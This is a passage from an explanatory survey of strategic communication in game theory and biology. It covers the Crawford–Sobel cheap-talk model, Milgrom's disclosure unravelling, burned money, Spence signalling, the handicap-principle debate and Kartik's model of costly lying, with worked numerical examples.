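# Costly lying in strategic communication: what makes a claim credible when the speaker can misreport

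## How strategic communication is modelled, and its two extreme cases

In game theory, strategic communication means communication between a speaker and a listener who want different things. The speaker knows a fact that the listener does not, and the listener hears from the speaker before making a decision that affects them both. Lying is costly when the speaker can misreport the fact but suffers for it, through a fine, a lost reputation, the work of faking evidence or a plain dislike of lying. The theory and most of its vocabulary come from two simpler cases that economists worked out in the early 1980s, one in which lying carries no penalty and one in which it is impossible.

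A stock analyst works at a bank that is underwriting a company's shares, which means selling them to the public. The analyst has studied the company and publishes a rating, which a client reads before deciding how much to pay. The analyst is the sender and the client is the receiver. The sender's type, which some papers call the state, is what the sender privately knows, here the true worth of the shares. The rating is the message, and the price the client will pay is the action. The bias, written b, is how much higher the analyst wants that price to be than the client would set it with full information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites studies of brokerage firms whose analysts gave inflated recommendations of stocks that their own firm had underwritten.

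An equilibrium consists of a strategy for the analyst, a strategy for the client, and a set of beliefs, all consistent with one another. The analyst's strategy assigns a rating to each type, and no type would do better with a different rating, given how clients respond. The client answers each rating with the price that is best given the client's beliefs after reading it. Those beliefs follow from the analyst's strategy by Bayes' rule, except after a rating that no type ever gives, where the rule does not apply. Much of the technical work in this field concerns what a client should believe on seeing such a rating. If each type gives a different rating, the types separate and the client learns the type exactly. If several types give the same rating, they pool, and the client learns only that the type is one of them.

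The condition on beliefs prevents the analyst from raising the client's estimates on average. Suppose the shares are equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and the client pays their expected worth. If the analyst rates everything "buy", the client learns nothing and pays 80 each time. If the analyst instead says "buy" for all the good shares and half the bad ones, and "hold" for the rest, a client who knows this pays about 87 after "buy" and 60 after "hold". "Buy" comes up three times in four, so the average price is again 80. The same holds for any habit the client understands, because the client's estimates then average out to the shares' true average worth.

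The analyst can, however, destroy information. A client who pays 80 for every share overpays by 20 for the bad ones and underpays by 20 for the good ones, so someone who happens to buy only bad shares still loses money. The client must also know the analyst's motives to avoid overpaying on average. A credulous client, who takes "buy" at face value, pays 100 for shares worth 60. Whether a false statement misleads someone therefore depends on whether they know the speaker's motives.

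### Cheap talk: lying is free

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, true or false, and nobody can verify them. The standard model is that of Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, usually known as the Crawford–Sobel model. In its simplest version the type t is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver picks an action a, and the payoffs are:

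- receiver: −(a − t)²
- sender: −(a − t − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t + b. Talk is "cheap" here only in the sense that neither payoff depends directly on the message. The sender may still dislike some consequences of talking. For example, an analyst might want clients to overpay for shares a little but not a lot, because clients who lose heavily take their business elsewhere. That worry depends on what the clients do and what the shares are worth, not on the words the analyst used.

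Complete honesty cannot be an equilibrium here, because if the client believed every number, an analyst of type t would announce t + b. A client who caught on would subtract b, and the analyst would then have reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect splits the range of types into intervals and reveals only which interval the type lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a counterexample to some of its steps, but they repaired the proof and the theorem still holds.

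The intervals follow from one condition. Take two neighbouring intervals, from x to y and from y to z. A receiver who learns only that the type lies in the lower interval chooses its midpoint, (x + y)/2, since all types in it are equally likely. For the upper interval the choice is (y + z)/2. A sender whose type is exactly y sits on the boundary and must be indifferent between the two messages. If that sender strictly preferred the upper one, types slightly below y would prefer it too and would defect. The boundary sender's ideal action is y + b, so indifference requires y + b to lie halfway between the two actions:

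y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4

Rearranged, this gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.

The rule also limits how many intervals can fit. With N intervals, the lowest of length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1, so NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals therefore require b to be below 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the only interval is the whole range, and the sender conveys nothing. A bias of a quarter of the range is large but not absurd.

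When b = 0.12, there can be at most two intervals, because three would require b below 1/12, or about 0.083. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, and the upper has length 0.74. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63. A sender at the cutoff, with type 0.26, most prefers a response of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of the receiver's two responses.

The cut is so far down because senders just below any higher cut would gain by saying "high". Suppose the parties tried to split the range evenly, with "low" for types under 0.5 and "high" for the rest. The receiver would answer 0.25 and 0.75. A sender at 0.45 wants 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, and so says "high", as does everyone else above 0.38. A receiver who notices this treats "high" as meaning anything from 0.38 up, and now answers 0.69 to "high" and 0.19 to "low". Then everyone above 0.32 says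 "high". The next round lowers the cut to 0.29, and it keeps falling until it settles at 0.26. By then "high" is so vague, and the action it brings so far above what the remaining low types want, that they keep saying "low". With b at 1/4 or more, the cut falls all the way to zero.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the sender's role and computes the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last row below follows from the same formulas.

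| Bias b | Most intervals | Interval lengths, lowest types first | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0833 |

Claims become less precise as they get higher. At b = 0.04, the lowest message narrows the type down to an interval of width 0.01, while the highest covers nearly half the range. Low claims can be precise because other senders have no incentive to make a claim that goes against their interest.

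The table gives the best case, but other equilibria exist. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is always one in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it. There is also one for every number of intervals up to the maximum. In this version of the model, both sides prefer more information to less, because the sender's average loss is always the receiver's average loss plus b². At b = 0.12 the sender's average loss is 0.0496, against 0.0144 if the sender could be held to the truth. Before learning the type, the sender would therefore prefer to be unable to lie. After learning it, the sender is again tempted to report a higher type than the true one, and the receiver knows this.

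Some of this depends on the details of the model. Honesty is easier when types come in coarse steps, because the sender cannot exaggerate by just a little. Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in *Cheap Talk* with types 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, full honesty fails because a sender of type 0 who claims to be 1/4 ends up 1/16 from their ideal action instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the smallest available lie overshoots by so much that telling the truth is better. For any fixed bias, honesty eventually breaks down as the steps get finer.

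Cheap talk conveys even less information when every type wants the same thing. An analyst who wants the highest possible price, whatever the shares are worth, will always pick the rating that brings it. If two ratings led to different prices, nobody would use the one with the lower price, so all the ratings in use must lead to the same price. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, draws the same conclusion for job applicants, who all want the higher wage and therefore all end up with the same one.

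A sender can sometimes make credible claims by comparing things. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who does not care which one the buyer takes. The seller can credibly say which good is better, since lying about the ranking gains nothing. If the value of each good, and of the buyer's alternative to buying, is an independent draw from the range 0 to 1, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an analyst's claim that one stock is better than another can be informative even when the analyst's claim that a stock is excellent is not.

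In cheap-talk models, words mean only what the sender's habits make them mean. If the sender swapped "buy" and "hold" throughout and clients adjusted, the equilibrium would be the same in every respect that matters. Pure cheap talk therefore has no good account of exaggeration, because a sender can claim too much only if a message has a meaning that doesn't depend on how senders use it, and as Kartik observes, the language of a cheap-talk game is indeterminate.

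### Verifiable disclosure: lying is impossible

At the other extreme, the sender may stay silent or be vague but cannot state a falsehood. The founding papers are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's example, a salesman can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it, either because a demonstration would expose the falsehood or because the law forbids it. Formally, a message is a set of possible types that includes the true one. A sender of type 3 may say "3", "between 2 and 5", or nothing, but not "4".

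The unravelling argument shows why a sender cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose the analyst has audited accounts showing that the shares are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The analyst can publish or withhold the accounts and wants the highest price.

1. Suppose every type withholds. Silence tells the client nothing and the client pays the average, 3. Analysts holding accounts that show 4 or 5 can do better by publishing, so they publish.
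2. Silence now means 1, 2 or 3, and the client pays 2 for it. The analyst with a 3 publishes.
3. Silence means 1 or 2 and brings 1.5. The analyst with a 2 publishes.
4. Only the analyst with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, and a client who meets silence pays 1.

Every analyst's information is revealed, including that of the analyst who said nothing. The same sender, who wants the highest price regardless of the truth, could convey nothing by cheap talk.

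Milgrom's own proof is shorter and doesn't use successive rounds. Any type can get its true worth by publishing everything, so in equilibrium no type gets less. The buyer's estimates must also average out to the true average, for the same reason as in the example of the 100 and 60 shares, so no type gets more either. In this equilibrium the buyer shows "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be. The buyer treats vague claims the same way. If the salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it only meets it.

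Evidence only needs to prove claims in the direction that the sender wants the receiver to believe. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove a given level of skill by playing, but cannot prove having no more than that, since anyone can play badly on purpose. This is enough for a sender who wants to look good. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, sets out the two cases for the Crawford–Sobel model. If senders can prove that their type is at least its true value, the highest types reveal themselves first, then the next highest, until every type is revealed. Being able to prove that their type is at most its true value creates no new equilibria, because few senders biased upwards want to be distinguished from higher types.

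Full disclosure is a strong conclusion, and many companies, candidates and sellers keep quiet without their audience assuming the worst. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) collects several of the reasons given in the literature for why this happens.

The most studied reason that senders may withhold evidence goes back to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye: the receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence to disclose. In Milgrom's game the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom recognised that this was extreme but did not explore the alternative. Suppose instead that the type, here the value of the shares, is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the analyst has accounts to show only half the time and cannot prove it when there are none. Silence can then come from analysts with nothing to show, whose shares are worth 0.5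 on average, or from analysts with something to hide. Let s be the price a client pays after silence. Analysts whose accounts show less than s withhold them, and s must equal the average value of all shares whose analysts are silent. The solution is s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Analysts with worse news than that stay silent, and the client cannot distinguish them from analysts who have no accounts. Withholding declines slowly as accounts become more common. Even when nine analysts in ten have accounts, those with news below about 0.24 stay silent.

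Disclosure may also cost money. If proving the type costs 0.1 in the same setting, an analyst publishes only when doing so raises the price by more than 0.1 over the price for silence. Types below 0.2 then keep quiet, and the client pays each of them 0.1, which is right on average, but cannot tell them apart. If receivers are naive and do not hold silence against the sender, the unravelling stops after its first step. In the example with five types, the client keeps paying 3 for silence, so the analysts with a 1 or a 2 gain by keeping quiet. The receiver's attention may also be limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's many pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman truthfully reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

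Ali and colleagues study a more basic failure of unravelling, in which the sender has nothing to gain from being known. A buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much a product is worth to them will pay exactly that much for it. Unravelling relies on some type in every pool wanting to break away, and that step is missing in such settings. Ali and colleagues show that the equilibria then range from full disclosure to none. Unravelling is thus a result about senders who all want to look as good as possible, have the evidence, can show it at no cost and face a receiver who knows all this.

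### Lying that is possible but not free

A sender with a large bias conveys nothing if lying is free and everything if lying is impossible. Few real claims fit either case. A taxpayer can understate income but risks an audit, and a manager can inflate reported profits but has to spend time and money falsifying the accounts. The analyst can call a poor stock excellent but risks losing future pay and standing. In experiments, people often hesitate to lie even when they would face no consequences.

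Such cases can be modelled by adding one term to the same framework. Each message has a literal meaning, "my type is m", and the sender's payoff is reduced by a cost that grows with the distance between m and the true type t, for instance k(m − t)², where k sets how heavily lying is penalised. When k = 0, lying has no cost and the model reduces to cheap talk. As k grows without limit, no false claim is worth making, and if the sender may also stay silent, the game approaches verifiable disclosure. Kartik's model connects the two extremes in this way. For any k in between, the analyst's cost of lying is very small for a slight exaggeration and becomes large as the exaggeration grows.

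## The cost of sending a message and the cost of faking it

In Kartik's model, only false messages are costly to the sender. The phrase "costly signal" also covers messages that are equally costly for every sender, and messages that are costly for everyone but less so for better senders. Any of these can make a claim credible, but the conditions differ, and so do the people who bear the cost.

Suppose that job applicants are either good or bad, and that each of them can claim to be good. Write V_G for what being hired is worth to a good applicant and V_B for what it is worth to a bad one. The claim costs them c_G and c_B respectively. If the employer hires everyone who makes the claim and nobody else, the good applicants will make it and the bad ones will not, provided that

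c_G ≤ V_G and c_B ≥ V_B

Only the condition on c_B deters lying, because it makes faking cost a bad applicant at least as much as the applicant would gain. The condition on c_G keeps the cost low enough for good applicants to make the claim, and it holds even when that cost is zero.

| Kind of cost | What the claim costs | Types separate when | What good senders pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned money | c for everyone | V_B ≤ c ≤ V_G | c |
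| Spence signal | less for good senders | c_G ≤ V_G and c_B ≥ V_B | c_G |
| Lying cost | nothing if true, c_B if false | c_B ≥ V_B | nothing |

### Education and burned money

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the best-known example of a signal that costs better senders less. Workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises any worker's wage by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much education, because for the others it costs more than the raise.

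Any y* in that range separates the two groups, and a higher one only makes the productive workers spend more. Even a y* near the bottom of the range can leave everyone worse off than if nobody signalled. If the two groups are the same size, everyone earns the average, 1.5, without signalling. With signalling, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive ones keep 2 − y*/2, which is below 1.5 for any y* above 1. Yet no productive worker gains by skipping the education, because the employer would then pay that worker 1. Signalling does benefit productive workers when they are rare. If they are one in five, the wage without signalling is 1.2, and with y* at 1.1 they keep 1.45.

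Spence called it a critical assumption that the signal costs productive people less. Otherwise, applicants who faced the same wages would all choose the same amount of education. The assumption is necessary when all applicants value the wage equally, but not in general, because a signal can also work when good senders have more to gain.

Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied such a case. They took the Crawford–Sobel model and let the sender publicly destroy money as well as talk. Burning a given sum costs every type the same, so the sender's payoff becomes −(a − t − b)² − c, where c is the sum burned. With types spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which type t burns 2bt and the receiver learns the type exactly. To check this, suppose the receiver takes a burned sum of 2bx as a sign that the type is x, and chooses the action x. A sender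 of type t who burns 2bx then gets

−(x − t − b)² − 2bx = −(x − t)² − b² − 2bt

Only the first term on the right depends on x, and it is largest when x = t. Each type therefore does best by burning its own amount.

This works because higher types gain more from a higher action. With b = 0.12, raising the action from 0.5 to 0.6 means burning an extra 0.024. The higher action is worth an extra 0.034 to a sender of type 0.6 but only 0.014 to a sender of type 0.5, so only the higher type burns the money. Burned money can't sort senders who all value the receiver's action equally, such as analysts who want the highest price whatever the shares are worth, because they would all be willing to burn the same amount.

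The receiver learns everything, but the sender would be better off with no means of communicating. At b = 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.134, compared with 0.098 if the receiver ignored the sender completely and 0.050 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

*A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2006) identifies an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. They had claimed that, starting from any cheap-talk equilibrium, the highest types could be made to reveal themselves by burning money without losing any of the cheap-talk messages below. Kartik could prove this in general only by giving up one of those messages, though the original theorem holds when types are uniformly distributed, and full revelation is always an equilibrium. Kartik also showed that, except in knife-edge cases, burned money never makes cheap talk informative where it would otherwise convey nothing.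 If the sender has very little money to burn, every equilibrium is close to a cheap-talk one.

Economists sometimes confuse burning money with Spence's signalling. *Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011), a laboratory test of burned money, describes Spence's applicants as burning money too, although Spence's result depends on education costing some applicants twice as much as others. Getting no education is the least costly choice for all of Spence's applicants, just as burning nothing is for every sender who can burn money. A lying cost differs from both because each type's least costly message is the truth, so an honest sender can be believed without incurring any cost.

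### When lying costs less than it gains

A lying cost that is too small to stop lying can still affect the outcome. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants are good. The employer gains 1 by accepting a good applicant, loses 1 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by rejecting either. Acceptance is worth 10 to any applicant. Claiming to be good costs good applicants nothing and bad applicants 4, whether or not the employer accepts them.

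If no bad applicant lied, the employer would accept every claim, and a bad applicant would gain 6 by lying. If all 70 lied, most claims would be false, the employer would reject them all, and the liars would have paid 4 for nothing. In equilibrium, therefore, bad applicants lie some of the time and the employer accepts some of the claims. Each side has to be indifferent between its two options, and this determines both rates:

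- The employer is indifferent only if a claim is as likely to be true as false. There are 30 true claims, so there must be 30 false ones, and a bad applicant lies with probability 30/70, or 3/7.
- A bad applicant is indifferent only if lying gains nothing on balance. If the employer accepts a share p of claims, this means that 10p = 4, so p = 0.4.

The employer accepts 24 of the 60 claims. On average, 12 of these are true and 12 are false, so the employer does no better than if it rejected everyone.

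| Cost of a false claim | Bad applicants who lie | Claims accepted | Employer's gain per 100 applicants | Gain to each good applicant | Total spent on lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/7 | 40% | 0 | 4 | 120 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 80% | 0 | 8 | 240 |
| 12 | none | 100% | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Doubling the cost of lying from 4 to 8 does not reduce lying. Lying would fall if the employer kept accepting 40% of claims, but the employer would accept more as lying became rarer, until lying was worthwhile again. Good applicants benefit because the employer believes them more often. Bad applicants get nothing on balance at either cost. The employer also gains nothing until the cost passes 10, the value of the prize, when lying stops and the employer's gain jumps to 30. At exactly 10, any lying rate from zero to 3/7 is possible.

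The number of bad applicants who lie depends on how much the employer loses by accepting one. If that loss were 3 instead of 1, the employer would tolerate only one false claim for every three true ones, and 10 of the 70 bad applicants would lie. The share of good applicants matters too. If 60 in 100 were good and the loss were still 1, the employer would gain 20 by accepting everyone, whatever they said. All the bad applicants would then lie, and the employer's gain would stay at 20 until the cost of lying passed 10, when the gain would rise to 60.

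The employer gains nothing from smaller costs because the decision is yes or no. Suppose instead that applicants receive a wage equal to 10 times the probability that they are good, given their claims. A lie that costs 4 breaks even when that probability is 0.4, which happens when 45 of the 70 lie. A lie that costs 8 breaks even at a probability of 0.8, and the average number of liars falls to 7.5. Under this wage rule, a higher lying cost makes claims more accurate well before it stops all lying.

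In the yes-or-no case there is also an equilibrium in which the employer ignores all claims and rejects everyone. Bad applicants then have no reason to lie. Good applicants must also stay silent, because if any of them made a claim while the bad ones did not, the claim would prove that the applicant was good and the employer should accept it. The employer must also believe that an unexpected claim is at least as likely to come from a bad applicant as from a good one. Bayes' rule allows this belief because nobody makes a claim in this equilibrium, but the belief is hard to defend. A good applicant loses nothing by making a claim and would do so for any chance of acceptance, whereas a bad one would need a chance above 40%. If the lie cost more than 10, a bad applicant would not lie even if acceptance were guaranteed. The equilibrium would also fail if a few good applicants told the truth out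 of habit. In cheap talk, the equilibrium in which nobody listens is more robust, because a claim costs good and bad senders the same.

### The handicap principle in biology

Biologists have argued for fifty years about whether the cost of sending a signal or the cost of faking it keeps animals honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail impresses peahens because it is a burden, so a male who survives with it must be of high quality. He called such signals handicaps and extended the idea to all animal communication. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, quote a later statement of the principle: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

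The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that seemed to confirm it. In the model, males choose how strongly to signal, and females respond to what they see. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, gives Grafen's cost function: a male's chance of survival is his quality raised to the power of his signal's strength. Each extra unit of strength cuts the survival chance of a male of quality 0.7 by 30%, and that of a male of quality 0.5 by half. A better male can therefore signal more strongly with the same chance of survival, just as Spence's more productive workers can get more education at the same cost. Every male who signals lowers his chance of survival, and many biologists concluded from the model that honest signals have to be costly.

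Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals can be honest even when honest animals bear little or no cost. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost but dies if it signals more, so every animal signals its true quality. A less drastic cost function can have nearly the same effect. At an honest equilibrium, the last small increase in the signal must cost an animal exactly as much as the animal gains from it. This sets how steeply the cost rises at the animal's true quality, but not below it. If the cost stays nearly flat and then climbs sharply just around the true quality, honest animals bear almost no cost.

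Whether a species has such a cost function depends on its biology. A peacock's tail advertises genetic quality, which shows up only in the survival and fertility of his offspring, so a peahen cannot check the claim in time or punish a false one. The effort of growing and carrying the tail has to deter faking, and honest males bear that cost too. A male sparrow's black bib advertises fighting ability, which another sparrow can check by starting a fight. The bib costs almost nothing to grow, but birds that display a bigger one than they can defend get attacked. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use low-cost signals where their interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim, and costly ones otherwise.

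A nestling's begging for food is closer to burning money. If begging is costly mainly because it attracts predators, the cost is the same for a hungry chick and a well-fed one, so honest signallers bear it too. Begging can still be honest, as Chisausky and colleagues explain, because food is worth more to the hungry chick.

Punishment is a flawed deterrent because animals respond to the signal they think another animal sent. If sparrows often misread one another's bibs, honest birds will end up in harmful fights, so signals enforced by punishment need to be precise. But punishment may keep signals honest for longer than the effort of producing them does. Natural selection favours animals that can grow an impressive tail with less effort, which can undermine the signal, much as generative AI may undermine written job applications. A sparrow cannot reduce the punishment for cheating in the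 same way, because other sparrows impose it.

Lachmann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human language. Saying "I am strong" takes no more effort than saying "I am weak", so the effort of speaking can't make either statement credible. But if listeners punish liars, words can carry reliable information between people with conflicting interests, and honest speakers face no penalty.

### Signals that are honest only some of the time

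Signals don't need to be completely honest to survive. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) argued that they only need to be honest on average. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) proposed partly honest communication as an alternative to costly signalling, one that is at least as plausible and doesn't require large costs. In the simplest cases, animals with the advertised quality always signal, those without it sometimes signal, and receivers sometimes respond.

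Applicants who face a lying cost of 4 behave this way. A claim raises the probability that an applicant is good from 30% to 50%, although full honesty would require a cost of 10. At a cost of 0.5, the same share of bad applicants would lie, but the employer would accept only one claim in twenty. True claims can have a cost too, as long as they cost less than false ones.

Partial honesty may also evolve more easily than full honesty. Scientific American describes a 1997 result by Bergstrom and others that the cost of keeping a signal fully honest can be so high that both signaller and receiver would be better off if it had never evolved, as with Spence's workers who would all prefer a world without signalling. This makes it hard to see how such a signal could evolve. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) simulated evolution in a simple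 game where a child can signal its need for help. Partly honest signalling was far more likely to evolve than the fully honest, costly kind.

Partly honest populations may not settle at a stable level of honesty, though. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, added the random noise that real evolution involves. Their simulated populations moved towards partly honest equilibria but often swung widely around them. In the job applicant example, such swings could arise because employers accept more claims when few applicants lie. Lying then succeeds more often, so more applicants lie, until employers become suspicious again.

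### Whether the handicap hypothesis survives

Penn and Számadó reject Zahavi's principle entirely. They argue that Grafen's males waste nothing, because each invests the amount that gives the best return for his condition. They see no evidence that costs make animal signals honest, and they regard the belief that Grafen proved Zahavi right as a misreading. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, call the misreading a logical error. The honest signals in Grafen's model are costly, but it does not follow that the cost makes them honest. A low-quality male is deterred because a bigger display would cost him more than it would gain. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) found that the cost paid by honest signallers can take any value without affecting whether honesty is stable. It can even be negative, meaning that the signal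 benefits its sender whatever the receiver does.

In the main reply, *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a general law, but they defend the handicap hypothesis as one of several ways in which signals can stay honest. Penn and Számadó take this hypothesis to mean that signals must be costly to be reliable, which free honest signals are enough to refute. Chisausky and colleagues take it to mean that signals can be reliable when they are costly and cost worse signallers more, which is true in Grafen's model. Both sides accept that the cost of faking is what deters faking, but they disagree about the evidence. Számadó and colleagues say it is already sufficient to reject the hypothesis, while Chisausky and colleagues leave it to field research to determine how often the hypothesis applies.

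Experiments that only make a signal more costly cannot show whether honesty depends on the cost of sending it or the cost of faking it. *Why not lie Costly signals enforce honesty in an experimental signaling game* tested pairs of blue jays. When the birds' interests conflicted, they often deceived each other if signals were low-cost, and much less if signals were costly. When their interests coincided, they were honest regardless of the signal's cost. But a signal that is more costly to send is usually also more costly to fake, so both accounts predict this result. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) tried to separate the two explanations by testing, in people, whether costs for high-quality senders were enough to produce honesty, or whether the balance of costs and benefits had to differ between high- and low-quality senders. The results favoured the second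 explanation.

If every animal in a field study is honest, none incurs the cost of faking, so measuring the costs they do incur does not reveal it. Lachmann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what happens to animals that depart from the honest signal. Chisausky and colleagues cite paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate fighting ability and probably cost very little to produce. Wasps whose markings exaggerate their ability suffer more aggression from other wasps.

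## Exaggeration when there is a highest possible claim

A job applicant who can only claim to be good or stay silent has one possible lie, and a single number describes its cost. An analyst who rates shares on a scale can also choose how far to exaggerate. Kartik worked out what such an analyst will say and what a client can infer when the scale has a highest rating.

In the version that Kartik solves explicitly, all types between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the analyst can claim to be any of them. The receiver's payoff is the same as in the Crawford–Sobel model, and a sender of type t who claims to be m gets

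−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)²

The cost of a lie grows faster than its size. An exaggeration of 0.2 costs four times as much as one of 0.1. At k = 1, a claim that misses the truth by some distance hurts the analyst as much as a price that misses the analyst's ideal by the same distance. Costs grow this way if an auditor catches misreports with a fixed probability and the fine rises ever more steeply with the size of the misreport, or if each further step in falsifying the accounts takes more effort than the last. In both cases the cost depends only on the claim and the truth, so the analyst bears it even if the client sees through the lie.

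### Why the truth would look like bad news

Suppose that clients believed every claim. An analyst who exaggerated by d would raise the price by d, gaining 2bd − d² at a lying cost of kd². However large k is, the gain exceeds the cost when d is small enough, because d² is then tiny compared with d. At b = 0.5 and k = 1, an exaggeration of 0.1 gains 0.09 and costs 0.01. Every analyst with room to exaggerate would therefore do so at least a little.

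Clients who understand this will mark every claim down. An analyst who reported the true type would then get less than the shares are worth, so the analyst still has to exaggerate just to get the price a fully informed client would pay.

The size of the exaggeration follows from one condition. Write ρ(t) for the type that an analyst of type t claims to be, and suppose that types separate, so that the client works out each type from the claim. An analyst of type t who copies the claim of type x then gets the price x, and the payoff is

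−(x − t − b)² − k(ρ(x) − t)²

In equilibrium no analyst gains by copying anyone else, so this expression must be largest at x = t. Its derivative with respect to x must therefore be zero there:

2b − 2k(ρ(t) − t)ρ′(t) = 0

The term 2b is what the analyst gains from a slightly higher price, per unit of price, and the other term is the extra lying cost. Rearranged, the condition is

ρ′(t) = b / [k(ρ(t) − t)]

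If higher types make higher claims, the left side is positive, so ρ(t) must be greater than t. Every separating type, except possibly the lowest, claims more than the truth.

The lowest type is the exception because it has nobody below it to stand apart from. A client who identifies type 0 pays 0, which is the worst possible price, so type 0 may as well save the cost of lying and claim 0. With that starting point, the equation has the solution

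ρ(t) − t = (b/k)(1 − e^(−kρ(t)/b))

The left side is the exaggeration, which starts at zero and rises towards b/k without reaching it. A larger bias therefore increases exaggeration, and a larger lying cost reduces it.

At b = 0.5 and k = 1, type 0.1 claims 0.35, type 0.2 claims 0.53 and type 0.3 claims 0.67. Exaggeration grows quickly near the bottom, where type 0.01 already claims 0.10. A lower claim would not distinguish type 0.01 from type 0, because the penalty for a small lie is so low that type 0 would copy the claim.

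A client who hears 0.67 infers that the analyst's type is 0.3 and pays 0.3. If an analyst of type 0.3 said "0.3" instead, the client would infer a type of about 0.07, the type that claims 0.3. The honest analyst would save a lying cost of 0.14, but the loss from the price would rise from 0.25 to 0.53. Every analyst in this range therefore lies, even though the client still infers the true type. The analysts would all be better off if they could agree to tell the truth and clients believed them, but each would then want to exaggerate again.

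### Why the claims run out

An analyst of type 1 cannot claim to be better than the truth, because the scale stops there. Since every separating type below has to exaggerate, the claims reach 1 before the types do. Setting ρ = 1 in the solution gives the type at which this happens:

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

At b = 0.5 this is 0.57 for k = 1 and 0.95 for k = 10. It approaches 1 as k rises but never reaches it, so no finite lying cost makes all types separate.

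Kartik proves this for any distribution of types with no gaps and any smooth cost function in which each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. When the truth is every type's least costly claim, the proof covers all equilibria, including those in which senders randomise or higher types make lower claims.

The result depends on the ceiling. If the scale ran up to 1.5 but the best shares were still of type 1, an analyst of type 1 would claim about 1.47 at k = 1, and all types could separate. At k = 0.5 the exaggeration would be larger, and the scale would again be too short for all types to separate. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) showed in *Credulity, Lies, and Costly Talk* that all types can separate at any positive lying cost when there is no highest type and no highest claim. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) draw the same contrast in *Truth and Deception* to explain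 why they put no bound on messages in their model.

The result also depends on small lies carrying almost no penalty. Suppose the analyst instead lost a fixed amount c for each unit of exaggeration. If c were at least 2b, the analyst would lose more than they gained from even the smallest exaggeration, and complete honesty would be an equilibrium. The same is true if the analyst loses at least b² for any lie, however small, because b² is the most that a believed lie can gain. Kartik's conclusion that some exaggeration always remains therefore applies to fines and falsification costs that start from zero, but not necessarily to a person who minds small lies as much as big ones. Bertomeu (2026) reports in *Private Languages* that a 2026 paper by Caskey finds that a cap on the penalty can make low types pool.

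### The pool at the top

In the equilibria that Kartik studies, types below some cutoff separate by exaggerating as described, and all types above it claim to be type 1. The cutoff is lower than the type whose exaggerated claim would reach 1, which is 0.57 when b = 0.5 and k = 1. Suppose that everyone below 0.57 separated and everyone else claimed 1. The client would pay about 0.78 for the top claim, the average of the types making it. An analyst of type 0.5, who is supposed to claim 0.92, would then prefer to claim 1, because the better price would be worth 0.20 and the extra lying cost would be 0.07.

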